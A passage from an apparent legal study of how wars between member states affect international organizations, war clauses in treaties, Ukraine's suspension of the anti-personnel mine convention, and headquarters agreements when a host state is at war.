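OPEC kept working because a government could remain a member and still stay outside a particular decision. Thirteen states can sell oil under an agreement that leaves one out. An organization that has to operate a single machine, such as a reactor, has less of this flexibility because it can't run only part of the machine.

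Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 tested membership differently, because Iraq claimed that Kuwait no longer existed. The UN Security Council declared the annexation void, and Kuwait's exiled government kept the country's seat. Later that month, OPEC ministers met in Vienna without Iraq and Libya and let producers exceed their quotas to replace the lost Iraqi and Kuwaiti oil. Iraq also remained a member of OPEC. A UN embargo cut it off from the oil market, and the UN Charter required states to obey the embargo, so OPEC did not have to decide whether one founder's attempt to abolish another changed their obligations under the OPEC Statute.

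### Russia and Ukraine in technical organizations

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 divided several organizations that do joint technical work. These organizations are the closest precedents for a joint AI body, although each differs from it in an important way.

The ITU is the clearest case of two countries at war belonging to the same technical organization. Russia and Ukraine both attended its main conference in Bucharest in autumn 2022. The members rejected Russia's candidate for secretary-general by 139 votes to 25 and voted Russia off the governing council, but neither vote affected its membership. In 2024 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board called on Russia to stop interference with European satellites, after complaints from Ukraine and several EU states. Ukraine could use the ITU against Russia because both were still members. India and Pakistan had done much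 the same in the aviation organization. The ITU's work is mainly coordination, however, and does not require Russian and Ukrainian engineers to share a building.

ITER does ask its members to build something together. The members are China, the EU's atomic energy community Euratom, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, and most of them contribute finished components instead of cash. Russia's included a ring-shaped magnet nine metres across, which left St Petersburg by ship in November 2022 and reached the site in February 2023, a year into the war, although sanctions made transport and payments harder. Russia was still a member in 2025.

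Ukraine is not a party to the *ITER Agreement*, which the project's seven members signed in 2006. The project therefore shows how an organization can continue when most of its members support one side in a war and another member is fighting on the other, but not how two members at war with each other would run a facility together.

That agreement also left the partners little choice but to keep Russia. It runs for 35 years, can end early only if all the parties agree, and has no clause for expelling one of them. After ten years any party except the host may withdraw by notice, but it still owes its share of the construction costs. The partners may have kept Russia because they were legally obliged to, but they also needed a magnet that only Russia had built, and none of them had to say which reason was decisive.

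Russia and Ukraine, by contrast, were both full members of the laboratory at Dubna. Eleven socialist states had founded it in 1956, and Ukraine became a member in its own right after the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine, Poland and the Czech Republic left after Russia's invasion. The institute's founding agreement and experiments continued, with Russia as host and by far the largest contributor.

Ukraine withdrew from the organization, which does not imply that the war had released it from the founding agreement. If anything, the withdrawal suggests that Ukraine thought the agreement was still in force, since a state has no need to withdraw from a treaty it believes has already lapsed. But the decision is weak evidence of Ukraine's legal position, because few governments would consider that point while the laboratory stood on enemy territory.

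Neither Russia nor Ukraine was a full member of CERN. Ukraine has been an associate member since 2016. Russia had observer status, and its institutes took part in experiments under a five-year cooperation agreement. In March 2022 the CERN Council suspended the observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russia. It let the existing agreement continue but confirmed in December 2023 that it would not renew it. The agreement expired on 30 November 2024, two years and nine months after the invasion. The decision not to renew affected about 500 specialists with ties to Russian institutes.

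Shared work became awkward well before that. From March 2022 the large collider experiments held back the author lists of their papers because some members refused to be listed beside Russian institutes. The collaborations compromised in early 2023 by naming the individual scientists but leaving out the Russian and Belarusian institutes. Data kept flowing in the meantime. The dispute was over public association with the enemy, which no rule on treaties addresses.

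CERN treated Dubna differently from Russia. Its Council restricted contacts with the institute in 2022, but in June 2024 it let their separate cooperation agreement continue, despite Ukrainian objections. Scientists attached to Dubna could therefore keep working at CERN after those attached to Russian state institutes had to stop. This is one of the few cases where an organization's separate legal personality had a visible practical effect. The Council dealt with the institute as an international organization, even though Russia hosted it and paid most of its budget.

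### Why the Council of Europe could remove Russia

The Council of Europe acted far faster than CERN because its founding treaty has a procedure for removing a member. Article 3 of its Statute requires members to accept the rule of law and human rights. Article 8 allows the Committee of Ministers to suspend a state that has seriously violated article 3 and to ask it to withdraw. If the state does not comply, the Committee may decide that it has ceased to be a member. The Committee suspended Russia's rights of representation on 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion began.

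On 15 March Russia gave notice that it was leaving. Under the Statute's withdrawal article, its membership would have continued until the end of the year, but the Committee ended it on 16 March. Russia remained bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty, for another six months. The European Court of Human Rights can still rule on what Russia did before 16 September 2022, and in July 2025 it found Russia responsible for widespread violations in Ukraine.

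The legal ground for expelling Russia from the Council of Europe was its breach of a membership rule. War alone would have been an odd ground, since Ukraine was also a party to the conflict and kept its seat. Russia and Georgia had fought in 2008, and Armenia and Azerbaijan in 2020. All four were members of the Council, and none lost its membership over those wars.

The same rule therefore produced opposite results, depending on what the other members wanted, because Article 8 allowed the Committee to act but did not require it to. The outcome differed in 2022 because the war was larger, the aggressor was clearer and political agreement was much stronger. An expulsion clause sets out what the other members may do to a belligerent, but is not much help in predicting whether they will do it.

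### Reading the silence

Most of the governments in these cases never explained their conduct in legal terms. Iran and Iraq did not say that OPEC's Statute obliged them both to remain members, and Russia's partners in ITER did not publish a legal opinion on why they kept accepting Russian magnets. Ukraine was unusual in putting a legal position in writing when it gave notice in 2025 that it was suspending the convention banning anti-personnel mines. A list of wartime members is weak evidence of customary law because it cannot show by itself that any state stayed because it felt legally bound to.

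Convenience explains much of the same conduct. A belligerent that resigns lets its enemy speak unopposed, loses its vote on the budget, and may have to apply for readmission later. After 1947, readmission to the postal union required the approval of two thirds of its members. A member that stays usually has to do little more than pay its annual contribution. Iran would have had good reason to remain in OPEC even if all its lawyers had advised that it was free to leave, and the Statute did allow it to leave by giving notice.

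The conduct of the other members is somewhat better evidence than that of the enemies. The postal congress treated Germany and Japan as members when it suspended them, and it had no obvious political motive to favour them. The Allied minutes and letters of the 1940s are better still because they give legal reasons, but they are nearly eighty years old and concern treaties on subjects such as mail and air navigation. Brownlie found the practice on such treaties "not entirely consistent" and asked for more recent examples.

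The selection of cases also biases the result, because most of these organizations were large, had their seats outside the fighting, and included many states at peace that wanted them to continue. The Dubna institute was an exception in that it stood on one belligerent's territory, and the other belligerent left. Neither ITER nor CERN had both enemies as full members. Recent practice therefore includes no example of two states that continued to run a laboratory together while their armies fought each other, so it cannot show whether the law would have required them to try.

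## Treaty clauses written for war

Few governments explain during a war why they still honour a treaty with the enemy, but many have agreed in advance what should happen to a treaty if war breaks out, in a provision called a *war clause*. The clause normally settles the matter, because under the 2011 articles a treaty's own rule on armed conflict takes priority over the general tests.

The table compares seven war clauses and the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which a state at war can use even though the clause does not mention war. Of the eight treaties, only the Chicago Convention and the EU treaty are founding treaties.

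| Clause | Who may invoke it? | Who judges? | Which duties stop, and towards whom? | How do they resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention on aviation (1944), article 89 | A state affected by war, or one that declares a national emergency | The state, then the ICAO Council if another member complains | Duties that limit its freedom of action, towards any member | No rule |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922), article XXII | A party at war, and later possibly the others | The party itself | All but two, towards all parties | When hostilities end |
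| Oil-pollution convention (1954), article XIX | A government that considers itself affected by war | The government, then the International Court of Justice | Any or all, towards all parties | By notice, once suspension is no longer justified |
| Ship-safety convention (1960), article VI | A government that considers itself affected by war | The government itself | Any or all of the technical rules, towards all parties | By notice, at any time |
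| Navigable waterways statute (1921), article 15 | Nobody has to | An international court, if a dispute gets that far | Duties that conflict with the rights and duties of belligerents and neutrals | Automatically |
| EU treaty, articles 347 and 348 | A member facing war, a threat of war or serious unrest | The European Commission and the EU's Court of Justice | Market rules that its emergency measures affect | When the measures end |
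| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), article X | Any party | The party itself | All, towards all parties, after three months | By joining again |
| Anti-personnel mine convention (1997), article 20 | Any party may give notice of withdrawal | No rule | None until the armed conflict ends | Not needed |

### Freedom of action and suspension by notice

Article 89 of the Chicago Convention provides that, in case of war, the Convention does not affect the "freedom of action" of the states concerned, "whether as belligerents or as neutrals". A state at peace gets the same freedom if it declares a national emergency and notifies the ICAO Council.

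Article 89 of the Convention lets a belligerent turn away its enemy's airliners while still admitting those of other states. This goes further than article 9, the ordinary rule for emergencies, which lets a state close its airspace temporarily only if the closure applies to the aircraft of all other states alike.

The drafters of article 89 did not define "freedom of action". The phrase fits what a state does with its own airspace, airports and aircraft much better than it fits the state's annual contribution to ICAO, and a belligerent could hardly use its own freedom of action to take away the enemy's vote. On this reading, the Convention stays in force, both enemies remain members and the Council can still meet. The drafters did not say whether undeclared hostilities count as war or when the freedom ends. A member that thinks another member has exceeded this freedom can take such questions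 to the Council, which may hear a dispute about article 89 under the 1972 aviation judgment.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States, had a more elaborate procedure. Under article XXII, a power engaged in a war which "in its opinion affects the naval defence of its national security" could suspend its obligations for the period of hostilities. It had to notify the other four that the emergency required the suspension, but nobody could overrule its opinion.

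The other powers then had to consult about changing the limits among themselves. If they could not agree, each could also suspend its obligations, even though it was at peace. This makes sense in an arms limitation treaty, because a state that builds ships for one war can use them against anyone afterwards. When the fighting ended, the obligations would resume and all five powers would meet to consider amendments.

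Two obligations continued throughout. A power at war could not turn ships it had agreed to scrap back into warships, and it could not take over warships that its yards were building for another country, as Britain had done in August 1914 with two battleships built for the Ottoman Empire. The treaty expired at the end of 1936, before any of the five powers had fought one another, so the procedure was never tested in a war between them, when it was most likely to be needed.

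Governments used a looser version for merchant shipping. The oil-pollution convention of 1954 and the ship-safety convention of 1960 both covered "war or other hostilities", so the clause could apply without a declaration of war. A government that considered itself affected, as a belligerent or a neutral, could suspend all or part of the rules but had to give notice at once. For example, it could keep the rules on lifeboats but stop requiring ships to broadcast warnings of ice and wrecks, because a broadcast could reveal a convoy's position.

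An organization would benefit if members could suspend one part of its treaty. Without a clause allowing this, a belligerent that wants to stop a single duty must meet the three conditions for separability in the 2011 articles. If the founding treaty of the four-state satellite centre had a clause like these, the attacked state could bar enemy engineers from its ground station by sending a letter, and the rest of the treaty would stay in force.

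Both shipping conventions limited a government's freedom to suspend them. The ship-safety convention preserved other governments' right to inspect the suspending state's ships in their own ports. The oil-pollution convention required a government to end its suspension as soon as it was no longer justified, and allowed either side in a dispute to go to the International Court of Justice. These terms gave the other parties an objective standard to argue from, which they did not have under the naval treaty.

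### Clauses that keep a treaty working

The 1921 statute on navigable waterways, drawn up at a League of Nations conference in Barcelona, opened rivers that serve several countries to the ships of all parties. Under article 15, the statute does not lay down the rights and duties of belligerents and neutrals, but it continues in force in wartime "so far as such rights and duties permit".

This clause applies without notice and does not suspend the statute as a whole. Each duty continues unless the law of war allows or requires something incompatible with it. A belligerent may be entitled to stop enemy barges on its stretch of the river, but it would still be bound by the statute's ban on charging neutral barges unreasonable tolls, because no belligerent right depends on charging such tolls.

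The clause is precise in theory but uncertain in practice, because the parties have to agree on what the law of war permits when they agree on very little. The statute let them take disputes to the Permanent Court of International Justice, but only after trying to get an opinion from a League of Nations body. This process would probably have been too slow to help a shipping company with a cargo of grain to deliver.

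The European Union's rules rely on consultation and a court. Article 347 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, formerly article 297 of the European Community's founding treaty, covers emergency measures that a member may have to take in four situations: serious internal disturbances, war, serious international tension that amounts to a threat of war, and obligations the member has accepted to maintain peace and security. The members must consult each other to keep such measures from disrupting the common market.

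Under article 348, formerly 298, the European Commission works with the state concerned to adjust measures that distort competition. The Commission or another member can go to the Court of Justice without the usual preliminary steps if it thinks the state is misusing its powers.

In comments the International Law Commission received in 2008, the European Commission described two uses of the clause. In one, Britain relied on it during the Falklands war of 1982 to keep stricter sanctions against Argentina than the Community as a whole had adopted. Argentina was not a member, so the case concerned the freedom of a member at war to depart from a common policy. The European Commission did not report any dispute over Britain's use of the clause.

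The second use did lead to a dispute. In the early 1990s Greece invoked article 297 for a trade embargo on its newly independent neighbour, the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia, in a dispute over that country's name. The European Commission did not accept that an argument over a name fell within the article, and it took Greece to court under article 298. The Court declined to order provisional measures. Greece lifted the embargo after settling the dispute in September 1995, and the case ended without a judgment.

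Francis Jacobs, the court's adviser in the case, had recommended rejecting the complaint. He thought judges had few legal standards for assessing whether a state was right to perceive a threat of war. If judges share his view, a court reviewing a war clause may be able to do little more than check for obvious bad faith. Still, Greece had to defend its reasons in public, which the naval treaty would not have required.

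The European Commission thought the Community's founding treaty could "theoretically" come under the International Law Commission's draft. It expected members to apply the treaty's own clauses instead, because those clauses deal specifically with armed conflict and because the Community has a special legal nature. It also pointed out that no armed conflict between members had occurred since the Community began. Articles 347 and 348 would cover only part of such a conflict, because they deal with the market and leave both enemies' membership and votes unchanged.

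The same comments describe a clause that depends on how a state behaves in a war. Under article 96 of the Cotonou Agreement of 2000, between the Community, its members and a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states, one side could take proportionate measures, normally after consultation, if the other failed to respect human rights, democratic principles or the rule of law. The European Commission considered that this could justify suspending parts of the agreement if a partner's army committed serious human rights violations during a war with another country, but that the outbreak of the war would not be enough. Such a clause lets the other side treat two belligerents differently without first deciding which of them started the war.

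### Withdrawal for "supreme interests"

Arms control treaties often have no war clause but let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardized its supreme interests. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known example.

The events do not have to include a war. A rival's secret weapons programme could jeopardize a state's supreme interests, while a border war over fishing might not qualify if it had no connection with nuclear weapons. The United States was at peace with Russia in 2001 when it used such a clause to leave their treaty on missile defence. The withdrawing state decides for itself whether the events are serious enough. Under article X it must describe them in a notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but neither the parties nor the Council can reject its reasons.

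The notice period is therefore the main restraint. It is three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was six months under the missile defence treaty. A withdrawing state remains bound until the period ends, which gives the other parties time to negotiate, offer guarantees or prepare for its departure. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the next day, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. The other parties have never settled whether this withdrawal was valid.

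Three months is a long time for a state under attack to wait to leave a treaty. If the treaty bans a weapon that might save its army, the state has to break the treaty, find a faster way out or do without the weapon. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the treaty that banned American and Russian medium-range missiles and, citing Russia's breach, suspended its obligations at once. A state can thus suspend its obligations until its withdrawal takes effect, provided that it has a separate legal ground for the suspension.

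A founding treaty can let a party withdraw if it decides that its supreme interests are in jeopardy. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which created an organization in The Hague to verify its ban on chemical weapons, allows this on 90 days' notice. The ban applies "under any circumstances", but a party may withdraw from the Convention even during a war.

### The mine convention and Ukraine's notice

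Under article 20 of the convention banning anti-personnel mines, a party may withdraw by giving six months' notice and a full explanation of its reasons. If it is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months expire, the withdrawal takes effect only when the conflict ends. A state that gives notice in peacetime may therefore be unable to leave if war breaks out before the notice period ends. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 delay a belligerent's departure in a similar way. States wrote both sets of rules for use in war, and letting a belligerent leave at will would free it from them when they mattered most.

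Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland wanted to be able to use mines against a possible Russian attack. Because they were at peace, they could leave the mine ban convention, and they did so after giving notice in 2025. The bar on withdrawing during armed conflict applied to Ukraine because it was at war with Russia, even though Russia has never joined the convention.

On 29 June 2025 Ukraine's president signed a decree on withdrawal from the convention banning anti-personnel mines, but the law that parliament passed on 15 July used the word "suspension" instead. According to Bereziuk, in *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention on the Prohibition of Anti-Personnel*, 299 deputies voted for the law, and the suspension lasts until Russia's armed aggression stops completely. Ukraine's one-sentence notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), gives 17 July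 as the starting date and refers to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties without naming an article.

Ukraine's foreign ministry explained the withdrawal by saying that the Ottawa Convention on landmines had put the country in an unjust position by limiting its ability to defend itself (Petrenko, 2025, *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*). According to a critical summary by Human Rights Watch (2025), the draft law on withdrawal relied on article 62 of the Vienna Convention, the rule on fundamental change of circumstances. The argument was that Ukraine joined the mine convention counting on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States undertook not to use force against it. On this reasoning, Ukraine could not foresee a war with Russia, and the invasion removed an essential basis of its consent.

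Two lawyers from Ukraine's defence ministry, Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, defended the decision in a personal capacity in *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (Articles of War, 2025). They report that Russian forces had used at least thirteen types of anti-personnel mine and that mines and other explosives contaminated about 23 percent of Ukraine's territory. Ukraine had warned the other parties in 2016 and 2018 about the position of a member attacked by a non-member, but by their account nobody responded. Ukraine nevertheless cut its stockpile from 5.584 million mines in 2015 to 3.364 million in 2020, while fighting Russian-backed forces.

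Zavorotko and Plotnikov also explain why Ukraine preferred suspension to withdrawal. The note accompanying the bill said that Ukraine shared the convention's aims and intended to comply again once the military threat had passed. If it had withdrawn, it would have had to rejoin.

### Whether a state that cannot withdraw may suspend

Article 20 regulates withdrawal but does not mention suspension. Ukraine inferred that the general law of treaties applies, under which article 62 offers suspension as a separate, milder remedy. The inference is reasonable up to a point, since states have suspended treaties that have a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause, and many treaties are written this way.

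The 1990 treaty limiting tanks, artillery and other conventional forces in Europe allowed members to withdraw only under a supreme-interests clause, with 150 days' notice. After Russia withdrew in November 2023, the United States and its allies suspended the treaty. Washington said that Russia's withdrawal and its war against Ukraine had fundamentally changed the circumstances. Zavorotko and Plotnikov mention a 1941 case in which the United States, while still neutral, cited the war as a fundamental change and stopped applying a convention on how heavily merchant ships may be loaded. They concede that this precedent hardly fits a convention meant for armed conflict, so they rely on the collapse of Ukraine's security guarantees and on Russia's alleged intention to destroy the country.

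Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, examines the opposite case in Articles of War's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). He first considers whether a right to withdraw includes a right to suspend, on the principle that a state which can do more can also do less. If so, the right to suspend should be subject to the same conditions as the right to withdraw. Ukraine's suspension would then be valid but have no practical use, because it would not take effect until the war ends, which is when Ukraine means to resume compliance.

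That leaves the grounds for suspension in the Vienna Convention. Of these, Kolb finds only changed circumstances at all plausible. The other parties have not consented to a suspension. Russia is not a party to the mine ban convention, so its use of mines cannot breach it, and article 60 of the Vienna Convention in any case protects humanitarian provisions from suspension for breach. Compliance puts Ukraine at a disadvantage but is physically possible, so impossibility of performance does not apply either.

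The critics disagree about changed circumstances. Human Rights Watch argues that Ukraine could have foreseen some armed conflict, whoever the enemy might be, and consented to the ban with that knowledge. Kolb answers that Article 62 excludes changes the parties actually foresaw, not changes they merely could have foreseen, and that somebody has to prove they foresaw them. He thinks Ukraine could argue that nobody foresaw such an imbalance between a party and an aggressor outside the convention. He also notes that no international tribunal has accepted a claim of fundamental change since the Vienna Convention came into force. *Racke*, the European Court of Justice's ruling on Yugoslav tariffs, is perhaps an exception, but the court applied a lenient test.

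The text of article 20 provides some of the missing proof. As Articles of War's *Ukraine Symposium* argues, the negotiators plainly foresaw that armed conflict might tempt a party to leave and wrote a rule to stop it. The rule applies whether or not the enemy is a party. Responsible Statecraft's *What use is a mine ban treaty if signers at war change* adds that the negotiators of 1997 rejected a proposal to allow suspension during conflicts with states outside the convention. If the negotiating record confirms this, it would badly damage Ukraine's case, because the proposal described Ukraine's situation almost exactly.

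The convention also forbids parties to use mines "under any circumstances" and does not allow reservations. Article 62 releases a state because circumstances have changed, but the parties promised to follow the ban whatever the circumstances. Kolb sees a possible reply, that the convention is primarily a disarmament treaty and only partly a set of rules for fighting. This reply might help with the duty to destroy stockpiles, but it is weakest for the use of mines, the main issue in the dispute.

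Article 73 of the Vienna Convention only leaves the effects of hostilities to other rules. It does not make article 62 unavailable during armed conflict, as Human Rights Watch contends it does, and the 2011 articles still allow states to invoke changed circumstances. Ukraine's position is no stronger under the 2011 articles, however, because they put the treaty's own war clause first and presume that treaties on the law of war continue.

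Self-defence does not change the result much, since the right to suspend treaties under the 2011 articles does not cover those designed for war. The *Ukraine Symposium* post similarly argues that even an undoubted right to fight back does not alter the rules on how to fight. It also rejects the defence of necessity, which excuses a breach in an extreme emergency, because the words "under any circumstances" appear to rule it out.

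On balance, the objectors have the better argument about the mine convention, because it delays withdrawal, its ban applies in all circumstances, and a proposal on wartime suspension was apparently rejected. A treaty with an ordinary withdrawal clause has none of these features, so the objections to Ukraine would not show that members of such a treaty cannot suspend it in wartime.

### The objections and the position in 2026

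The Vienna Convention's three-month period for objections ran until mid-October 2025. On 15 October the Swiss government decided that Ukraine's suspension was incompatible with international law and announced that it would formally object on 17 October (Swiss Federal Council, 2025). Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* lists Norway, Belgium, Austria, New Zealand and Colombia among the other objectors. Australia, France, Ireland and the United Kingdom also sent objections or other messages of opposition, according to Responsible Statecraft. Because of the objections, Ukraine could not complete its suspension without first seeking a settlement.

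The United Nations, which keeps the convention's official records, declined to decide whether Ukraine could suspend it. In a letter of 29 July 2025, the UN disarmament chief left any dispute to the parties. They met in Geneva that December and, after difficult negotiations, adopted a final report. In it, they declared that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation and consequently its obligations" and called on Ukraine, "as a State Party", to engage further within the convention's framework.

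Zavorotko and Plotnikov had argued that such a meeting has no power to judge violations and that its opinion would hardly be authoritative for Ukraine. They are right that it is not a court, but a joint statement by the parties about what their treaty means is good evidence for interpreting it, and makes it harder for the next state that tries to do the same.

Ukraine still maintains that it has suspended the convention, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (November 2026) reports that Ukraine has acquired, produced and used new anti-personnel mines, including types delivered by drone. Human Rights Watch counts Ukraine among the convention's 162 parties and considers it in violation. The organization helped found the campaign against mines, so it is not a neutral observer, but the parties' own report supports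 its legal conclusion. The convention therefore remains in force and Ukraine is still a party, although its army does not observe the ban.

A clause that bars members from withdrawing during a war suits a treaty that bans a weapon better than one that sets up a joint project. If a belligerent lays mines despite a ban, other states can condemn it and may in time shame it into stopping. If two enemies cannot leave a shared laboratory, they keep their votes and debts, but the clause does not make their engineers work together.

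### What silence means

Most treaties have no war clause. Comparing them with treaties that have one supports opposite conclusions about what the omission means.

A treaty's wartime clause does not reliably show what its drafters thought the law would be without it, because drafters often write a clause for certainty, whatever they think the default is. The waterways statute of 1921 provides that it continues in wartime, which may suggest that its drafters assumed treaties otherwise stop. The naval treaty of 1922 allowed its parties to suspend it, which may suggest the opposite assumption. Britain, France and Italy joined both treaties within a few years and are unlikely to have held both beliefs about the general law, so at least one of these inferences must be wrong, and probably both are.

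The oil-pollution and ship-safety conventions of the 1950s and 1960s had war clauses, but their successors of the 1970s do not. Governments may have dropped the clauses to remove the right to suspend the conventions, or because they thought general international law already gave them that right. The International Maritime Organization, which administers these conventions, could not settle the point. It told the International Law Commission that, to its knowledge, nobody had ever raised the matter there, and that it found it "difficult to see" how the conventions could operate fully during armed conflict, "if they continue to operate at all". Its founding treaty also has no provision on how the organization is to work in wartime.

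These comments are weak evidence that the shipping conventions stop applying in war. They come from a secretariat, not from the governments that made the treaties, and cite no occasion on which a state suspended anything. A war clause would also make less difference in these conventions because they generally do not apply to warships, even in peacetime. The pollution convention of the 1970s exempts naval vessels, requiring only that states make them act consistently with its rules as far as is reasonable and practicable.

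A war clause can also make a treaty weaker evidence of how war affects treaties that lack one. In its letter of January 1948, Britain's Foreign Office gave the 1919 air navigation convention as an example of a treaty suspended between enemies. But that convention had a clause preserving the parties' freedom of action in war, in almost the same words as article 89 of the Chicago Convention. Britain may only have been applying that clause, so the example is weaker support for a general rule that war suspends treaties between enemies.

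The International Law Commission declined to write a presumption of continuity partly to avoid this kind of reasoning. Under its articles, if a treaty says nothing about war, that does not show whether it continues in force, and the lawyer must then apply the general tests.

A treaty's silence about a wartime question is more informative when the treaty addresses war elsewhere. The mine convention delays withdrawal in armed conflict, so its omission of suspension is hard to explain as an oversight. The same reasoning would apply to a founding treaty that allows members to withhold data from each other in wartime but does not mention contributions. A belligerent could still argue that it may stop paying, but the other members would reply that the drafters had considered war and released it only from the duty to share data.

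## Headquarters agreements when the host state is at war

The rules and precedents on founding treaties concern what states owe one another. They apply only indirectly to a headquarters agreement, which is between the host state and the organization, because the organization is not at war with anybody. The headquarters agreement may matter more to the staff than the founding treaty, since keeping the founding treaty in force does little to help them if the host state stops issuing visas or sends soldiers into the building.

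### Why no code covers these agreements

In 1986 governments adopted a companion to the Vienna Convention for treaties to which international organizations are parties. Article 74, in the text of the Centre for International Law's *1986 VCLTIO* (1986), leaves open the effect of hostilities between states, in the same words as article 73 of the older convention. It also leaves open what happens if the organization ceases to exist or a state gives up its membership, and a war could lead to either. The 1986 convention cannot enter into force until 35 states have joined it. In 2024 the University of Oslo's page on the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) still listed it as "not in force".

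The 2011 articles could have filled the gap, but governments disagreed about whether to cover organizations' treaties. Brownlie (2007), in *Third report on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties*, listed eight governments that wanted to include them: Austria, Bulgaria, China, Indonesia, Jordan, Morocco, Nigeria and Romania. India, Malaysia, South Korea and the United Kingdom were opposed. Britain argued that organizations vary enormously and that armed conflict may raise very different issues for them than for states. Brownlie agreed with Britain and thought the proposal rested on "a less than mature consideration" of the difficulties.

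In 2007, the International Law Commission asked international organizations about their practice, according to its online guide. It had received four replies by mid-February 2008. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the International Atomic Energy Agency had no comments, and the European Commission saw little need to widen the project. Only the International Maritime Organization (IMO) discussed a headquarters agreement.

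When the matter came up again in May 2010, Caflisch said that including these treaties would require new research and delay the work considerably, and he suggested leaving them for later. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 3051st meeting* (2010), Bernd Niehaus of Costa Rica thought it unwise to exclude them because many organizations play an important role in this area, but he gave way to the majority. Shinya Murase of Japan supported the exclusion because the articles supplemented a convention on treaties between states.

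In its final commentary, the International Law Commission justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that organizations "rarely if ever engage in armed conflict" to an extent that could affect their treaties. This is a poor reason for leaving out headquarters agreements, because an agreement can be at risk even when only the host state is fighting. The Commission more or less concedes this in the next sentence, where it notes that an organization might be in the position of a third party to the conflict and that some of the articles might then apply "by analogy".

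The Commission did not work out the analogy, but most of it is straightforward. The organization takes the place of a third state that has a treaty with a belligerent. The same procedure applies to the headquarters agreement as to any other treaty, so the host would have to give notice before suspending it, and the organization could object.

The annex is harder to apply to headquarters agreements, which are not among its twelve types of treaty. The closest type it lists is treaties on diplomatic relations. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires a state to respect and protect an embassy's premises and archives even in armed conflict. If a government owes that much to its enemy's embassy, it is hard to see why it should owe less to an organization that isn't its enemy. But the rule usually protects premises that diplomats have already left, and an organization needs its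 headquarters to stay open.

### What the maritime organization expected

The IMO has its seat in London under a 1968 agreement with the United Kingdom. In comments that the International Law Commission received in 2008, it pointed out that neither this agreement nor its 1983 agreement with Sweden on the World Maritime University deals with armed conflict. It thought some provisions might still apply in wartime, but that others, "if not the treaties in their entirety, would doubtless be suspended for the duration".

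"Doubtless" is a strong word for a claim made without a reason or an example. The comments also do not distinguish a war in the host's capital from one fought overseas. Britain fought an overseas war in 1982 against Argentina, another member of the organization, while the headquarters was in London. The comments do not mention that war or any suspension of the headquarters agreement because of it.

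The case for keeping a headquarters agreement in force during war starts from the organization's separate legal personality. Britain's reason in 1948 for treating treaties between enemies as suspended was that normal relations had ended. That reason does not apply here, because the host and the organization can go on exchanging letters, paying bills and meeting each other's officials.

Immunities are also most useful in war, when a government has more reason than usual to search a building, read the mail or detain an employee with an enemy passport. Immunities that lapsed when fighting began would protect staff only in peacetime, when they have little to fear. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which lawyers call the General Convention, entitles UN officials and their families to the same help in getting home "in time of international crisis" as diplomats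 receive.

Still, the IMO's claim is plausible for some provisions, though much less so for whole treaties. Immunities mostly require the host to refrain from certain acts, which it can do even under bombardment. But headquarters agreements also promise services such as visas, police protection, electricity, telephone lines and quick passage through customs. A host under attack may be unable to supply these. A temporary inability is a fair ground for pausing those duties, but not for searching the archives.

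### Clauses on duration, notice and security

The text of the agreement may settle much of this. The table compares the UN's agreement with the United States on its New York headquarters, the World Health Organization's (WHO) agreement with Switzerland on its seat in Geneva, and an agreement between Israel and UNRWA, the UN agency that assists Palestinian refugees. The last is not a full headquarters agreement, but it covered premises, staff and services in the same way.

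| | UN and United States (1947) | WHO and Switzerland (1948) | UNRWA and Israel (1967) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does it last? | Until the UN moves its seat out of the United States | No end date | Until "replaced or cancelled" |
| What notice ends it? | No clause | Two years, after a year of failed talks on revising it | No clause |
| What about the host's security? | No clause, but Congress added a reservation of its own | The host may take precautions and must then contact the WHO | The host's help is subject to the needs of military security |
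| Who settles disputes? | Three arbitrators | A tribunal of three | No clause |

The American agreement is the most protective on duration. Only the UN can decide to move its seat from the headquarters district, and the agreement lasts as long as the seat is in the country. Even after a move, the provisions needed for an orderly closure and the disposal of property would continue. The agreement gives the United States no express right to withdraw. A lawyer for the host could argue that such a right is implied, but would have to explain why the parties made the agreement's duration depend on a decision they left to the UN alone.

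The New York agreement has no war clause, but some of its provisions are well suited to wartime. American authorities must let members' representatives travel to and from the headquarters "irrespective of the relations existing between" their governments and the United States. If public services such as power or water are interrupted, the authorities must give the UN's needs the same importance as those of essential American government agencies.

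The United States and the UN disagree about whether the UN Headquarters Agreement lets the host state refuse entry on security grounds. When Congress approved the agreement in 1947, it declared that nothing in it weakened the right of the United States to safeguard its own security and to control the entry of foreigners to the country outside the headquarters area. The UN has not accepted this as a limit on its rights. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, who was due to address the General Assembly. The UN's legal counsel replied that the agreement contained no such security exception. The Assembly then moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva to hear him.

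Switzerland's agreement with the WHO explicitly preserves the government's right to take precautions for the country's security. If the government uses that right, it must contact the WHO as quickly as circumstances allow so that the two can agree on measures to protect the organization's interests. The WHO must also cooperate to prevent its work from harming Swiss security.

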